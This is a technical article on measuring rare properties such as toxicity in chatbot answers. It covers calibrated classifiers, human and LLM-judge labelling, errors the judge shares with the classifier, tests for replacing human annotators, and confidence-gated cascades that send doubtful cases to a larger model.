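Labelling a separate sample for every version of a product is expensive for a company that runs many experiments. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest avoids this. The company sorts classifier scores into ranges and uses a shared labelled sample to estimate what fraction of views in each range belongs to a category. For each version, it multiplies these fractions by the share of that version's views in each range and adds up the results. In about 300 checks against direct labelling by a language model, the method's 95% confidence interval contained the directly measured value 92% of the time.

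The shared method assumes that a score means the same thing in every version. In one experiment, Pinterest tested filters that removed items with high scores for two categories. Direct labelling showed reductions of 0.70 and 0.31 points, but the shared method showed reductions of 1.03 and 0.49, about 50% larger, possibly because the filter acted on the same scores that the method used for measurement. Some users may have received similar items that the classifier had missed, which would make low scores a less reliable sign of harmless content than before.

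Pinterest also compares versions day by day, which let it detect a reduction of about 4% that a single round of direct labelling could not confirm. Daily repetition averages out random noise but not a bias in the scores, which would favour the same version every day.

#### Checking the flagged answers

When a property is rare, false alarms are the most dangerous error, and labelling flagged answers from both versions removes them. Suppose people read 1,000 flagged answers each from A and B, and find that correctly flagged toxic answers make up about 0.40% of A's traffic and 0.24% of B's. The difference is 0.16 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.04, and it no longer depends on the classifier's specificity.

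The ratio between the two confirmed rates is also correct, since 0.24 is 60% of 0.40, just as 0.3 is 60% of 0.5. If a study has no false positives and misses the same share of cases in both groups, the ratio of the two rates is unbiased, although the difference is not. *Identification of vaccine effects when exposure status is unknown* (2021) calls this a well-known result in epidemiology.

The only remaining assumption about the classifier's errors is equal sensitivity, but this can be badly wrong. If B is as toxic as A but phrases its insults more politely, and the classifier catches 48% of its toxic answers instead of 80%, B's confirmed rate will also be 0.24%. Labelling unflagged answers can show which explanation is right. In 5,000 unflagged answers from B, people would find about 3 toxic ones if B had really improved and about 13 if it had only become more polite.

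## Using a larger model as the reference

Hand labelling is least efficient among the unflagged answers, because so few of them are toxic. Many teams therefore give most of the sample to an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to label text, and treat its labels as correct when they test the small classifier. At Do Rosario and Atef's price of about nine dollars per thousand checks, 20,000 labels would cost around $180. But the judge also makes errors, and some may be the same as the classifier's.

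### From human labels to judge labels

The team starts with answers that people have already labelled, such as the 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ones in the running example. The answers should come from the traffic the team wants to measure. The judge gets the same guidelines and context as the labellers. The team can use a third of the labels to improve the prompt but should keep the rest for measuring the judge's errors, because a prompt tuned on all of them would look better than it is.

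If the judge does well enough, it labels a much larger random sample. The team compares these labels with the classifier's flags, and people read every answer where the two models disagree.

Suppose the judge finds 90% of toxic answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. In 20,000 random answers, 100 of them toxic, it would flag 90 toxic answers and about 100 harmless ones. That gives a toxicity rate of 0.95%, almost twice the true rate of 0.50%. The classifier would flag 478 of the same answers, 80 toxic and 398 harmless. If the two models' errors are unrelated, they disagree on about 520 answers. People check those 520 instead of all 20,000, and the corrected rate is 0.50%.

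### Which figures to report

This judge is about 99.5% accurate, but other judges with the same accuracy would give very different rates. Here are two that each labelled 10,000 answers, 50 of them toxic:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers found | 10 | 40 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 10 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Reported rate | 0.2% | 0.8% |

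Kappa shows that B is the better judge, but the team needs the sensitivity (20% for A, 80% for B) and the specificity (99.9% and 99.6%) to see that A's rate is too low and B's too high. If half of the labelled sample consists of flagged answers, the team has to weight these measures by each group's share of the traffic, as it did for the toxicity rate.

### Tests for replacing people with a judge

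*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes using the disagreement between people as the standard for deciding whether a judge is good enough to replace them. No value of kappa or accuracy settles that question. The test needs at least three people and a sample of 50 to 100 texts.

The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the judge match the remaining people's labels. Suppose three people label an answer toxic, toxic and harmless, and the judge labels it toxic. With the third person left out, the judge matches both remaining labels and the third person matches neither, so the judge wins. With the first person left out, the judge and the first person each match one remaining label, and the tie counts as a win for both.

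For each person, this gives the percentage of texts on which the judge did at least as well as the person, and the percentage on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Because human labels cost more, the test subtracts an allowance from the person's percentage. Calderon and colleagues use 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for trained labellers and 20 for experts. The judge beats a person if its percentage is significantly higher than the person's reduced percentage. It passes if it beats at least half of the people, so a judge that is somewhat worse than every expert can still pass.

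The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompt, but results varied within a dataset. On a collection of summaries, for example, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and consistency.

#### A test for changing groups of labellers

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that the earlier test requires the same people to label every text, which is often impractical. Their version needs only three labels per text, from anyone. It draws a random sample of the texts, takes three human labels for each and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one label per text with the judge's and recalculates alpha. It repeats this process several hundred times.

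By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If people have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by at most 0.04. The judge passes if the drop in alpha stays within this limit in at least 95% of the repetitions. In simulations with 100 texts, judges that were more accurate than the people passed 88% of the time, and less accurate judges passed under 5% of the time.

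Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of the 201 combinations of model and dataset passed, and 95 passed when each model used its best prompt. All the judges passed on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews labelled for sentiment, but none passed on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset. A team therefore cannot assume that a judge validated for sentiment will also work for toxicity.

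A model can pass for people as a whole but fail for one group. On DICES-350, a dataset of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed for Latinx raters.

Neither test is enough for a rare property. A random sample of 100 answers would usually contain no toxic ones, so the team has to include many flagged answers, and the result then applies only to that mixture. A judge as good as a typical person can also be a poor reference. If one answer in 200 is toxic and the judge wrongly calls one harmless answer in 200 toxic, as a person might, the measured rate roughly doubles. The tests also cannot detect errors that the judge shares with the people it is compared with.

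### When both models make the same errors

The procedure worked in the example because the classifier and the judge made unrelated errors. In the table below, each model makes the same number of errors in both columns, but in the second column the classifier also flags 80 of the 100 answers that the judge wrongly flags, and misses 8 of the 10 toxic answers that the judge misses.

| In 20,000 answers, 100 of them toxic | Errors unrelated | Errors mostly shared |
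|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers that both models flag | 72 | 78 |
| Harmless answers that both models flag | 2 | 80 |
| Toxic answers that both models miss | 2 | 8 |
| Answers on which the models disagree | 520 | 352 |
| Classifier's precision against the judge's labels | 15% | 33% |
| Classifier's sensitivity against the judge's labels | 39% | 83% |
| Toxicity rate after people settle the disagreements | 0.50% | 0.86% |

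The classifier's true precision is 17% and its true sensitivity is 80%. Shared errors make its precision look twice as high as it is. They also reduce the number of disagreements, and a team could easily mistake that reduction for a sign of quality. Since people read only the disagreements, they never see the 80 harmless answers that both models flag.

When the judge's and the classifier's errors are unrelated, the judge's labels understate the classifier's sensitivity instead. More than half of the answers that the judge labels toxic are harmless. The classifier correctly leaves nearly all of those unflagged, but they are counted as misses.

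People can correct most of the error by also reading the answers that both models flag, which adds only 158 answers in the second column and lowers the rate to 0.46%. The 8 toxic answers that both models miss are much harder to find because they are among 19,490 answers that neither model flags. A random sample of 1,000 of those answers would include none of the 8 about two-thirds of the time.

Testing the judge on the original hand-labeled answers first can show whether it shares the classifier's errors. About 833 of the 1,000 flagged answers are harmless. A judge with unrelated errors would call about 4 of those toxic, but the judge in the second column would call about 167 toxic. If a judge is wrong much more often on the classifier's false alarms than on other harmless answers, its agreement with the classifier is weak evidence that a flag is correct.

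#### How often judges repeat a small model's errors

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured shared errors directly in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with fast, cheaper versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini and DeepSeek. The test data were 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, with human labels from seven public benchmarks. The texts included chemistry answers, health advice, learners' essays and chatbot replies.

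The small models were often as accurate as the larger ones. Jev was significantly better than a larger judge in four of 27 comparisons and significantly worse in four. Decider was better in eight and worse in five. In the main runs, the larger judges cost 29 to 357 times as much.

On all seven datasets with graded scales, Jev and the larger judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels. On one collection of assistant replies, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and labels. A team without the human labels would have thought the models far more accurate than they were.

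Rao and Callison-Burch then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of those seven datasets, 84 in total. The three larger judges gave 252 verdicts on them, and 242 of these (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Some repetition is expected even if errors are unrelated, because a judge may often give the same wrong answer under the same criterion. To estimate how much, they counted how often each judge gave that answer for other texts with the same criterion and human label, which predicted about 127 repeats.

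| Confident errors by | Larger judges | Verdicts that repeated the error | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, graded scales | Fast versions | 242 of 252 | 127 |
| Jev, graded scales | More expensive versions | 238 of 251 | 130 |
| Jev, yes-or-no health criteria | Fast versions | 32 of 36 | 10 |
| Decider, graded scales | Fast versions | 218 of 252 | 121 |

The most confident errors are an extreme subset. Across all of Jev's errors on the graded scales, the judges repeated 58% to 68%, depending on the dataset, compared with an expected 27% to 54%. Still, a larger model used as a check is least likely to catch the errors about which the small model is most confident, which limits what a team can gain by sending it only doubtful cases.

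Adding more judges of the same kind did not solve the problem. The median verdict of the three larger judges still matched Jev's wrong answer on 82 of the 84 errors.

#### Model errors or bad labels?

An "error" in this study is any difference from the human label, and human labels can be wrong, as Seo and colleagues found in fact-checking benchmarks. The datasets record several people's ratings for 72 of Jev's 84 confident errors. The raters disagreed on 62 of those 72, so many of the "errors" may be defensible answers.

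When the models disagree with the human labels, the models sometimes seem to be right. One chatbot answer included the claim that an SD card doesn't need a power supply. Two of three raters rated the answer entirely accurate, but every model rated it only partially accurate. In another dataset, raters had to decide whether a reply made good use of a given fact. Eighteen of the replies came with no fact, yet the official label was "yes" for all 18. Jev labeled 16 of them "no".

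Other differences may come from rules that the models never received. The trained raters had graded essays by students learning English, and had probably learned how many mistakes to expect. The models received only the written scale, where the top level meant "native-like facility", and most graded far more harshly. Jev matched the label for 13% of the essay grades. The written scale alone does not explain the harsh grades, because Decider got the same instructions and matched 47%, or 51% with a different type of question, which is about as often as the two raters agreed with each other.

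Bad labels and disputed cases are a less convincing explanation for the health criteria. Physicians had agreed unanimously on 11 of the 12 health cases the researchers examined, yet the judges still gave the same answer as Jev in 32 of 36 verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch cannot separate the possible causes, which include unwritten rules, shared training material, overly literal reading and a tendency to avoid top grades.

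A team can check its own cases by having people reread a sample of answers where both models' labels differ from the human one, without seeing any earlier labels. If the original label was careless, they correct it. If it depends on an unwritten rule, the team should add that rule to the guidelines and the judge's prompt. If the label holds up and the rule was already in the prompt, the models share a real weakness, and people need to keep labelling such cases.

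### When a larger model is worth using

A judge also has to be more accurate than the classifier it checks, and size alone does not ensure that. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared 14 decision models with four generative judges on eleven benchmarks. Most tasks were to pick the better of two answers. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the systems. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can recognise correct answers, LLMBar tests whether it can tell which answer follows the instructions, and RewardBench 2 tests whether it can pick the best of four answers.

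| System | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench with reference answer | RewardBench 2 with reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DReX-Max | 83.7 | 88.3 | 87.0 | 91.0 | 81.8 |
| d1-ultra | 84.6 | 87.6 | 86.7 | 93.4 | 79.1 |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3 | 87.4 | 81.7 | 91.4 | 75.4 |
| Kev-4B | 66.6 | 71.8 | 57.3 | 88.0 | 68.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1 | 74.2 | 76.2 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4 | 87.8 | 82.7 | – | – |
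| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1 | 89.6 | 87.8 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | – | – |

Five of the decision models, including the first three in the table, did not differ significantly from GPT-5.6 without reasoning on any of five benchmarks. They ranged from 6.6 points worse to 4.3 points better, so this doesn't prove they are equal. But a team that uses DReX-Max would probably gain little from checking it against GPT-5.6 without reasoning, and would be worse off checking it against Claude Haiku.

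The small models trailed the reasoning judges most clearly on JudgeBench, where a judge often has to work out the solution itself. Even the strongest small models scored 10 to 12 points below GPT-5.6 on long inputs. Most were also much less accurate when the worse answer was more elaborate.

Subramanian's experiment with Qwen3.5-4B, a generative model about the same size as Kev-4B, suggests that reasoning matters more than size here. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B scored 65.6% on JudgeBench, close to Kev-4B's 66.6%. With reasoning, it reached 84.0%, but a typical judgment took 117 seconds, compared with 0.7 for Kev-4B.

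#### What a reference answer adds

GPT-5.6 also wrote one short reference answer for each question, and the small models checked whether an answer's conclusion agreed with it. Eleven of the 14 small models scored 90% to 93% on JudgeBench with this method, which was not significantly different from the reasoning judges. The method is cheap when many answers share a question. Picking the best of 16 answers cost about half a cent with one reference and 16 calls to Jev, compared with eight cents for GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

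On RewardBench 2, the reference made the three strongest models in the table less accurate, perhaps because many of its questions have no single correct answer. If the reference is wrong, the small model will also tend to reject correct answers and accept wrong ones that match the reference. Its agreement with GPT-5.6 is therefore weak evidence that either model is accurate.

#### Calibration

Subramanian measured calibration by expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated probability and how often it was right. Jev had the smallest gap of any system, 0.019, and three other decision models had gaps between 0.024 and 0.031. The generative judges' gaps ranged from 0.038 to 0.087. But Cloudflare's Clef, also a decision model, had a gap of 0.132, so decision models were not better calibrated in general.

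Every pair appeared in both orders, so the first answer was better exactly half the time. Calibration at a prevalence of 50% does not carry over to traffic in which 0.5% of answers are toxic. On Rao and Callison-Burch's yes-or-no criteria, an earlier version of Jev had larger gaps, up to 0.096. A model with good average calibration can also still make confident errors that a larger judge repeats.

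### Training the classifier on the judge's labels

Some teams use the judge's labels to both train and test the small classifier. This saves a lot of human work, but agreement between the two models then provides almost no evidence of accuracy.

Suppose 0.5% of a chatbot's answers are toxic, and another 1% quote an insult in order to criticise it. If the judge wrongly calls 60% of the second group toxic, a classifier trained on its labels will learn to make much the same mistakes. These mistakes add about 0.6 percentage points to the toxicity rate measured with either model, which is more than the true rate. If the team tests the classifier on new answers labelled by the same judge, it may get an excellent score, but that score only measures how well the classifier agrees with the judge.

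The connection between two models can be less obvious. Perplexity's published training code for Decider uses a version of GPT-5.6 to label artificial examples, and another version of GPT-5.6 was among the judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's study. The number of these examples Decider learned from is not public. Jev's training data are secret, so a buyer cannot rule out a similar connection.

Choosing a judge from another company helps only partly. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a 2025 study by Elliot Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even across companies. It is safer to use a test set that people have labelled without seeing the judge's labels, and that the team hasn't used to train the classifier or write the judge's prompt. People can also correct some of the training labels, starting with the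 kinds of text the judge has labelled badly.

### When the judge or its prompt changes

A company may update a judge without changing its name, and this can change the measured error rates of a classifier that has stayed the same. Suppose an update reduces the judge's false flags from 0.5% to 0.2% of harmless answers. If the judge's and the classifier's errors are unrelated, the classifier's sensitivity against the judge's labels rises from 39% to 56%, while its true sensitivity stays at 80%.

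Changing the prompt can have similar effects. When Rao and Callison-Burch added a fixed instruction and definitions of "met" and "not met" to their questions, Jev's accuracy rose by 10.7 points on chemistry answers and 1.0 point on health advice. With the same addition, Decider's accuracy rose by 3.4 points on chemistry answers but fell by 7.6 points on health advice.

Some judges also vary from run to run. The fast version of GPT-5.6 gave the same verdict on only 71 of 82 pairs when run twice. A team should measure this variation before attributing a small change to an update.

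With each batch of labels, the team should store the judge's exact version (if the vendor reveals it), the prompt, the settings and the date. It can rerun the judge on the same human-labelled answers every month and after every known change. If the judge's error rates have shifted, the team can use the current judge to relabel last month's sample, so that both months' classifier figures are measured against the same reference.

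## Sending doubtful cases to a larger model

A larger model can do some of the daily scoring as well as check the classifier afterwards. In a cascade, the small classifier scores every text, and the larger model decides the cases where the classifier's confidence is low. The metric counts the final verdicts from both. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, the opening page of Jev's documentation, lists "confidence-gated routing" among the patterns for using Jev.

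### From a score to an escalation

Suppose a fact checker gives one claim a 97% probability of being supported and another a 20% probability. It labels the first "supported" with 97% confidence and the second "unsupported" with 80% confidence. If the confidence threshold is 90%, the first verdict stands and the second claim goes to the larger model. The larger model receives the claim and its source but not the checker's verdict, and its verdict on the claim is final.

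In the running example, the team could send every answer with a middling toxicity score to the larger model. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 answers have such scores, and the larger model finds 90% of the toxic ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| Classifier's score | Answers | Actually toxic | Counted as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, accepted as toxic | 200 | 190 | 200 |
| Middling, escalated | 5,000 | 270 | 267 |
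| Low, accepted as harmless | 94,800 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 500 | 467 |

The reported rate is 0.47%, close to the true 0.50%. The classifier alone would give 2.39%, and the larger model alone 0.95%. The cascade does better than the larger model alone because it doesn't send that model the 94,760 easy harmless answers, about 470 of which the model would have wrongly flagged.

This result assumes that the larger model is as accurate on doubtful answers as on others, which is optimistic. If the larger model repeated half of the classifier's 1,980 false alarms on these answers, the reported rate would be about 1.4%.

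### Price and speed

The cost of a cascade is

cost = cheap model's cost + share escalated × larger model's cost

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, measured both costs at Carnegie Mellon University. Jev cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 Astra, at a low reasoning setting, cost $12.18. If 30% of cases are escalated, 1,000 judgments cost

$0.044 + 0.30 × $12.18 = $3.70

or about 30% of the price of using GPT-6 for everything. At the 5% in the toxicity example, they would cost $0.65. The first stage barely matters to the bill, since running Jev on 1,000 cases costs about as much as sending four of them to GPT-6.

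Other decision models have similar prices. Rao and Callison-Burch report that Jev costs 4.2 cents per million input tokens and Perplexity's Decider costs 2 cents, with no charge for output. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) reports that Microsoft has released a competitor, Microsoft-Decision-1, for tasks such as classification and verification.

The formula can underestimate the cost because doubtful cases are often harder, and providers charge for the extra text a reasoning model generates on them. In the main test by Li and colleagues, the cascade escalated 31.5% of cases but cost 41.4% as much as GPT-6 alone, so an escalated case cost about 1.3 times as much as the average case.

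Jev's median response time was 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.89 for GPT-6. An escalated case has to wait for both models. In a live test on 510 cases, a cascade escalated just under half of them and had a median time of 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 for GPT-6 alone. The slowest 5% of cases took more than four seconds in both setups.

### Confidence against a coin flip

Choosing cases by confidence is only worthwhile if it works better than sending the same number of random cases to the larger model. Do Rosario and Atef, whose company sells claim verification, made this comparison with their 495 claims. Jev and the larger model, GPT-6 Astra, disagreed on 75 claims. Jev was right on 41 of them and GPT-6 Astra on 34.

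| Arrangement | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims passed | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Cascade, 30% escalated by confidence | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| 31% escalated at random | 73.4% | – | $2.81 |
| Only Jev's errors escalated | 82.9% | 12.1% | $1.60 |

The cascade was about as accurate as GPT-6 at a third of the cost, but so was escalating cases at random. Choosing cases by confidence scored 0.65 to 2.51 points higher than choosing at random at all six escalation shares tested, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The cascade cost 61 times as much as Jev alone and scored 0.8 points higher, a difference that could also be due to chance.

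The cascade also passed a larger share of the unsupported claims than GPT-6 did, by about five percentage points, because it kept Jev's verdicts whenever Jev was confident. A team that replaced GPT-6 with this cascade could see its reported rate of unsupported claims fall even if its chatbot had not improved.

#### Telling claims apart and recognising errors

The last row of the table shows how much a cascade could gain if the classifier's confidence identified its errors perfectly. A classifier can separate supported from unsupported claims well even when its confidence doesn't indicate which verdicts are wrong.

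Suppose a classifier scores 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims, and returns only 0.9 or 0.1. It gives 0.9 to 90 of the supported claims and 10 of the unsupported ones, and 0.1 to the rest. Its AUC for separating the two groups is 0.90, which is very good. But its confidence in its verdict is 0.9 for every claim, whether the verdict is right or wrong. Its AUC for separating correct verdicts from errors is therefore 0.5, and a cascade using that confidence could do no better than escalate claims at random.

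On the 495 claims, Jev's AUC was 0.868 for separating supported from unsupported claims but only 0.722 for separating its correct verdicts from its errors. A vendor's figure for how well a classifier separates texts therefore doesn't show how well its confidence will work in a cascade. To find that out, the team has to measure the AUC for separating the classifier's correct verdicts from its errors, which requires labelled texts.

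### When the larger model is clearly better

Li and colleagues came to a more favourable conclusion about confidence. In most of their cascade tests, Jev judged which of two answers was better. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. They set the confidence threshold to 0.9 using 96 labelled pairs, then applied it unchanged to 1,610 others from the RewardBench and JudgeBench benchmarks.

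They later ran the whole procedure live on two new sets of pairs, mostly about knowledge, mathematics and code. For these sets they used stricter thresholds, 0.95 and 0.99, based on 100 labelled pairs from each.

| Test pairs | Jev | GPT-6 | Cascade | Escalated | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
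| Both benchmarks (1,610) | 90.9% | 92.5% | 93.4% | 31.5% | 41.4% |
| Two new sets (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |

Across the two benchmarks, the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 1.7. It can beat the larger model because some of the verdicts it accepts from Jev are right where GPT-6 would have been wrong. On the new sets, where Jev was much weaker, the cascade matched GPT-6 but had to send it three quarters of the pairs. It saved only a quarter of the fee and almost no time.

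#### Why the two studies disagree

The tasks explain much of the difference. On the 495 claims, GPT-6 was only half a point better than Jev, so even a random mixture of their verdicts would on average score between 73.3% and 73.8%, almost as good as GPT-6 alone. On JudgeBench, where GPT-6 was almost 12 points better, sending a random 65% of pairs to GPT-6 would give about 88.9%, compared with the cascade's 92.2%. On the two new sets, sending the same share at random would give about 86.6%, compared with the cascade's 90.2%.

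The studies also emphasise different comparisons. The main result from Carnegie Mellon compares the cascade with GPT-6 alone, but a random mixture of the two models can also match GPT-6 when both are equally good. The researchers did include a random control in a retrospective analysis of 4,850 judgments, where the cascade scored 90.2% and random escalation scored 89.0% for the same spending. Do Rosario and Atef observed gains in a range that includes this 1.2-point advantage, but could not confirm them. Their confidence interval for the difference between the cascade and GPT-6 was eight points wide, so a gain of this size could easily go undetected.

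Rao and Callison-Burch tested cascades that ran Jev first and sent doubtful cases to fast, cheaper language models. When they chose thresholds on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the largest average gain over the best single model was 1.5 points, and the cascade did worse than that model on six of nine datasets. Choosing thresholds with hindsight raised the largest gain only to 2.0 points, mainly because the larger models repeated Jev's errors. But on seven datasets, a cascade could match the best larger model for less than half its cost.

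The studies support cascades mainly as a way to save money when the larger model is clearly better, which may often not be the case in fact checking. Li and colleagues measured an accuracy of 87.3% for Jev and 88.4% for GPT-6 on 3,000 answers to questions with a source text, compared with 68.4% and 95.9% on logic puzzles. Before building a cascade, a team should compare both models on its own labelled texts. If they are about equally accurate and make the same kinds of errors, the cheaper model alone is the better choice.

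The first stage also needs useful confidence scores. On JudgeBench, with GPT-6 as the second stage and the threshold chosen the same way, replacing Jev with GPT-4.1 mini saved less than 2% of the fee because GPT-4.1 mini was rarely confident enough. Using Gemini 3 Flash as the first stage was cheap, but it made the cascade 4.4 points less accurate than GPT-6 because too many of the Flash verdicts it accepted were wrong. A team that uses an encoder as its first stage should expect to test the encoder's confidence scores too.

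### Setting the threshold on local labels

The best threshold depends on the team's texts and on both models. Li and colleagues recommend choosing it with about 100 labelled cases from the team's own traffic. The team runs both models on every case, then works out what the cascade would have output at each of several thresholds.

For each case, the team records a difference d:

- 1 if the cascade is right and the larger model is wrong
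- −1 if the cascade is wrong and the larger model is right
- 0 if both are right or both are wrong

The average of d is the cascade's gain or loss in accuracy. A team willing to lose two percentage points could pick the lowest threshold at which the average is at least −0.02. But with 100 labels, a threshold can meet that limit by luck, so the recommended rule uses a pessimistic estimate instead:

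lower bound = average d − 1.645 × standard deviation of d / √(number of labels)

The team picks the lowest threshold whose lower bound is at least −0.02. If no threshold qualifies, it escalates everything.

Suppose that at a threshold of 0.9 the cascade loses two of 100 cases to the larger model and wins none. The average is −0.02, which would just pass. The standard deviation is 0.141, so the lower bound is

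−0.02 − 1.645 × 0.141 / 10 = −0.043

and the threshold fails. In one of the two new sets, a threshold of 0.9 had the same average and lower bound, so the researchers moved to 0.95, at which the cascade lost nothing.

They simulated both rules by repeatedly drawing labelled pairs from their two benchmarks. When the rule used only the average, the chosen cascade lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of draws. With the lower bound and 96 labels, this happened in about 5% of draws, and in 0.6% when each benchmark had its own threshold. The formula is less reliable with small samples. If the cascade and the larger model do equally well on all 100 cases, the standard deviation and the lower bound are both zero, even though a true loss of up to about 3% could produce the same result by chance.

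The test cases also have to be separate from those used to choose the threshold. When Do Rosario and Atef used the same 495 claims for both, their cascade appeared to score 75.8% for $1.62 per 1,000 claims. With separate claims, it scored 74.1% for $2.92. The chosen threshold was also unstable. Over 1,000 repetitions on different subsets, it escalated 17% of claims in 669 runs and 65% in 253.

#### Adapting the rule to a metric

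For a rare property such as toxicity, almost any threshold would pass this test on 100 random answers. The team again needs a weighted sample with extra toxic answers, and it should set a separate limit for each kind of error.

For example, a team worried about unsupported claims could calculate d only on those claims and limit how many more of them the cascade may pass than the larger model does. In the 495-claim study, a stricter threshold escalated 65% of claims and cost $6.43 per 1,000 claims. With it, the cascade passed 27 of the 198 unsupported claims, about the same as GPT-6's 28. The researchers identified this threshold with hindsight, so it would need testing on new claims.

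### Resetting the threshold after a shift

A threshold that works on one mix of texts can fail on another. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the larger model, Li and colleagues used 96 labelled pairs, two thirds of them from RewardBench, to choose a threshold of 0.7, which they applied to the average of d rather than its lower bound. Their cascade was 0.8 points more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone on RewardBench but 4.8 points less accurate on JudgeBench. A product's cascade could likewise become less accurate if its traffic moved from everyday questions to technical ones, even if the models and threshold stayed the same.

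Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied such changes directly in *SHIFT-JEV*. They used small open language models from the Qwen and Phi families as decision models and did not test Jev itself. A model withheld its answer when its confidence was too low. In a cascade, that case would go to the larger model. The researchers set the thresholds on labelled data so that, with 90% confidence, at most 10% of the accepted answers would be wrong. This guarantee holds only if later cases resemble the labelled ones.

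They then tested each model on nine kinds of changed data, including new subjects, different shares of each label and reworded answer options. Each model was trained three times, giving 27 tests per model. The table shows how many exceeded the 10% limit.

| Confidence measure | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest label probability | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
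| Score trained to predict errors | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

The trained score also used the gap between the two most likely labels and the number of options. The trained score helped but did not restore the guarantee. On two of the changed datasets, bank customers' questions and tweets about finance, 30% to 60% of the smaller model's answers were wrong even among the 5% with the highest confidence. Raising the threshold therefore does not always make the accepted answers reliable, although these tasks had 77 and 20 possible labels, which makes them much harder than deciding whether an answer is toxic.

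#### Noticing the change

The share of escalated cases is a warning sign that takes no extra work to collect. At a threshold of 0.9, the Carnegie Mellon cascade escalated 25% of RewardBench pairs but would have escalated 60% of the pairs in the two new sets. That increase would more than double the bill for the larger model, so the team would probably notice it.

A classifier's confidence can stay the same when some classes become more common. In simulated streams of news articles, Saeed and colleagues made some topics up to 100 times as common as others. Monitors based on confidence or embeddings detected 0% to 1% of these changes. A test that compared how often each label was predicted in the latest 50 texts with its usual frequency detected 95% to 99%. This test would be far less effective for rare toxicity, because 50 answers in the running example contain only about one flagged answer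 on average.

#### Getting new labels

After an alarm, the safest temporary measure is to send every text to the larger model, if that model is known to work on the new texts. Switching to a stricter threshold prepared in advance may not be enough. On exam questions from many subjects, switching thresholds reduced the share of simulated streams that exceeded the 10% limit from 98% to 44% for the smaller Qwen model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger Qwen model.

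The team then has to label new cases and choose the threshold again. Saeed and colleagues tried this with 160 labelled cases for each new kind of data, after retraining the models. It worked for one set of customer requests, where the models could answer 45% and 67% of cases with error rates below 5%. For the finance tweets, the models answered only 1% and 7% of cases under the new thresholds, and 40% and 27% of those answers were wrong. For the bank questions, the models withheld every answer.

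A stricter error limit requires more labelled cases. With a limit of 5%, the researchers' full method withheld every answer on familiar data in five of six runs, even with 400 labelled cases to check the threshold. A team that wants very few errors among accepted cases should expect to label a larger sample or send most cases to the larger model.

### Auditing the accepted cases

A cascade never sends a confident error to the larger model, so the error stands however good that model is. In the main Carnegie Mellon test, 15% of Jev's errors had a confidence above the threshold and so became final. Li and colleagues also found that confident errors were more common when the worse of two answers was more elaborately written. In those cases, 7.9% of Jev's verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was the more elaborate one.

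Jev's confidence did not predict its errors when it was tested on detecting hallucinations in 200 general answers without a source text. Its accuracy was 53.5%, but its average confidence was 0.91. The AUC for detecting its errors from its confidence was 0.498, about chance, so no threshold would have usefully separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The other two models tested on these answers were no better, so escalating to either would not have helped much.

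Such errors can leave both the metric and the escalation share unchanged. Suppose the chatbot in the running example starts giving 400 more toxic answers that contain no rude words, and the classifier labels them all harmless with high confidence. The true toxicity rate rises from 0.5% to 0.9%, but the cascade still escalates 5% of answers and its measured toxicity rate stays at 0.47%.

The team can detect this by having people read a random sample of the answers accepted as harmless. In a sample of 2,000, they would find about one toxic answer before the change and about nine after it. Nine in 2,000 is about 427 in the whole group of 94,800. Adding these to the 467 answers already counted as toxic gives a rate of 0.89%.

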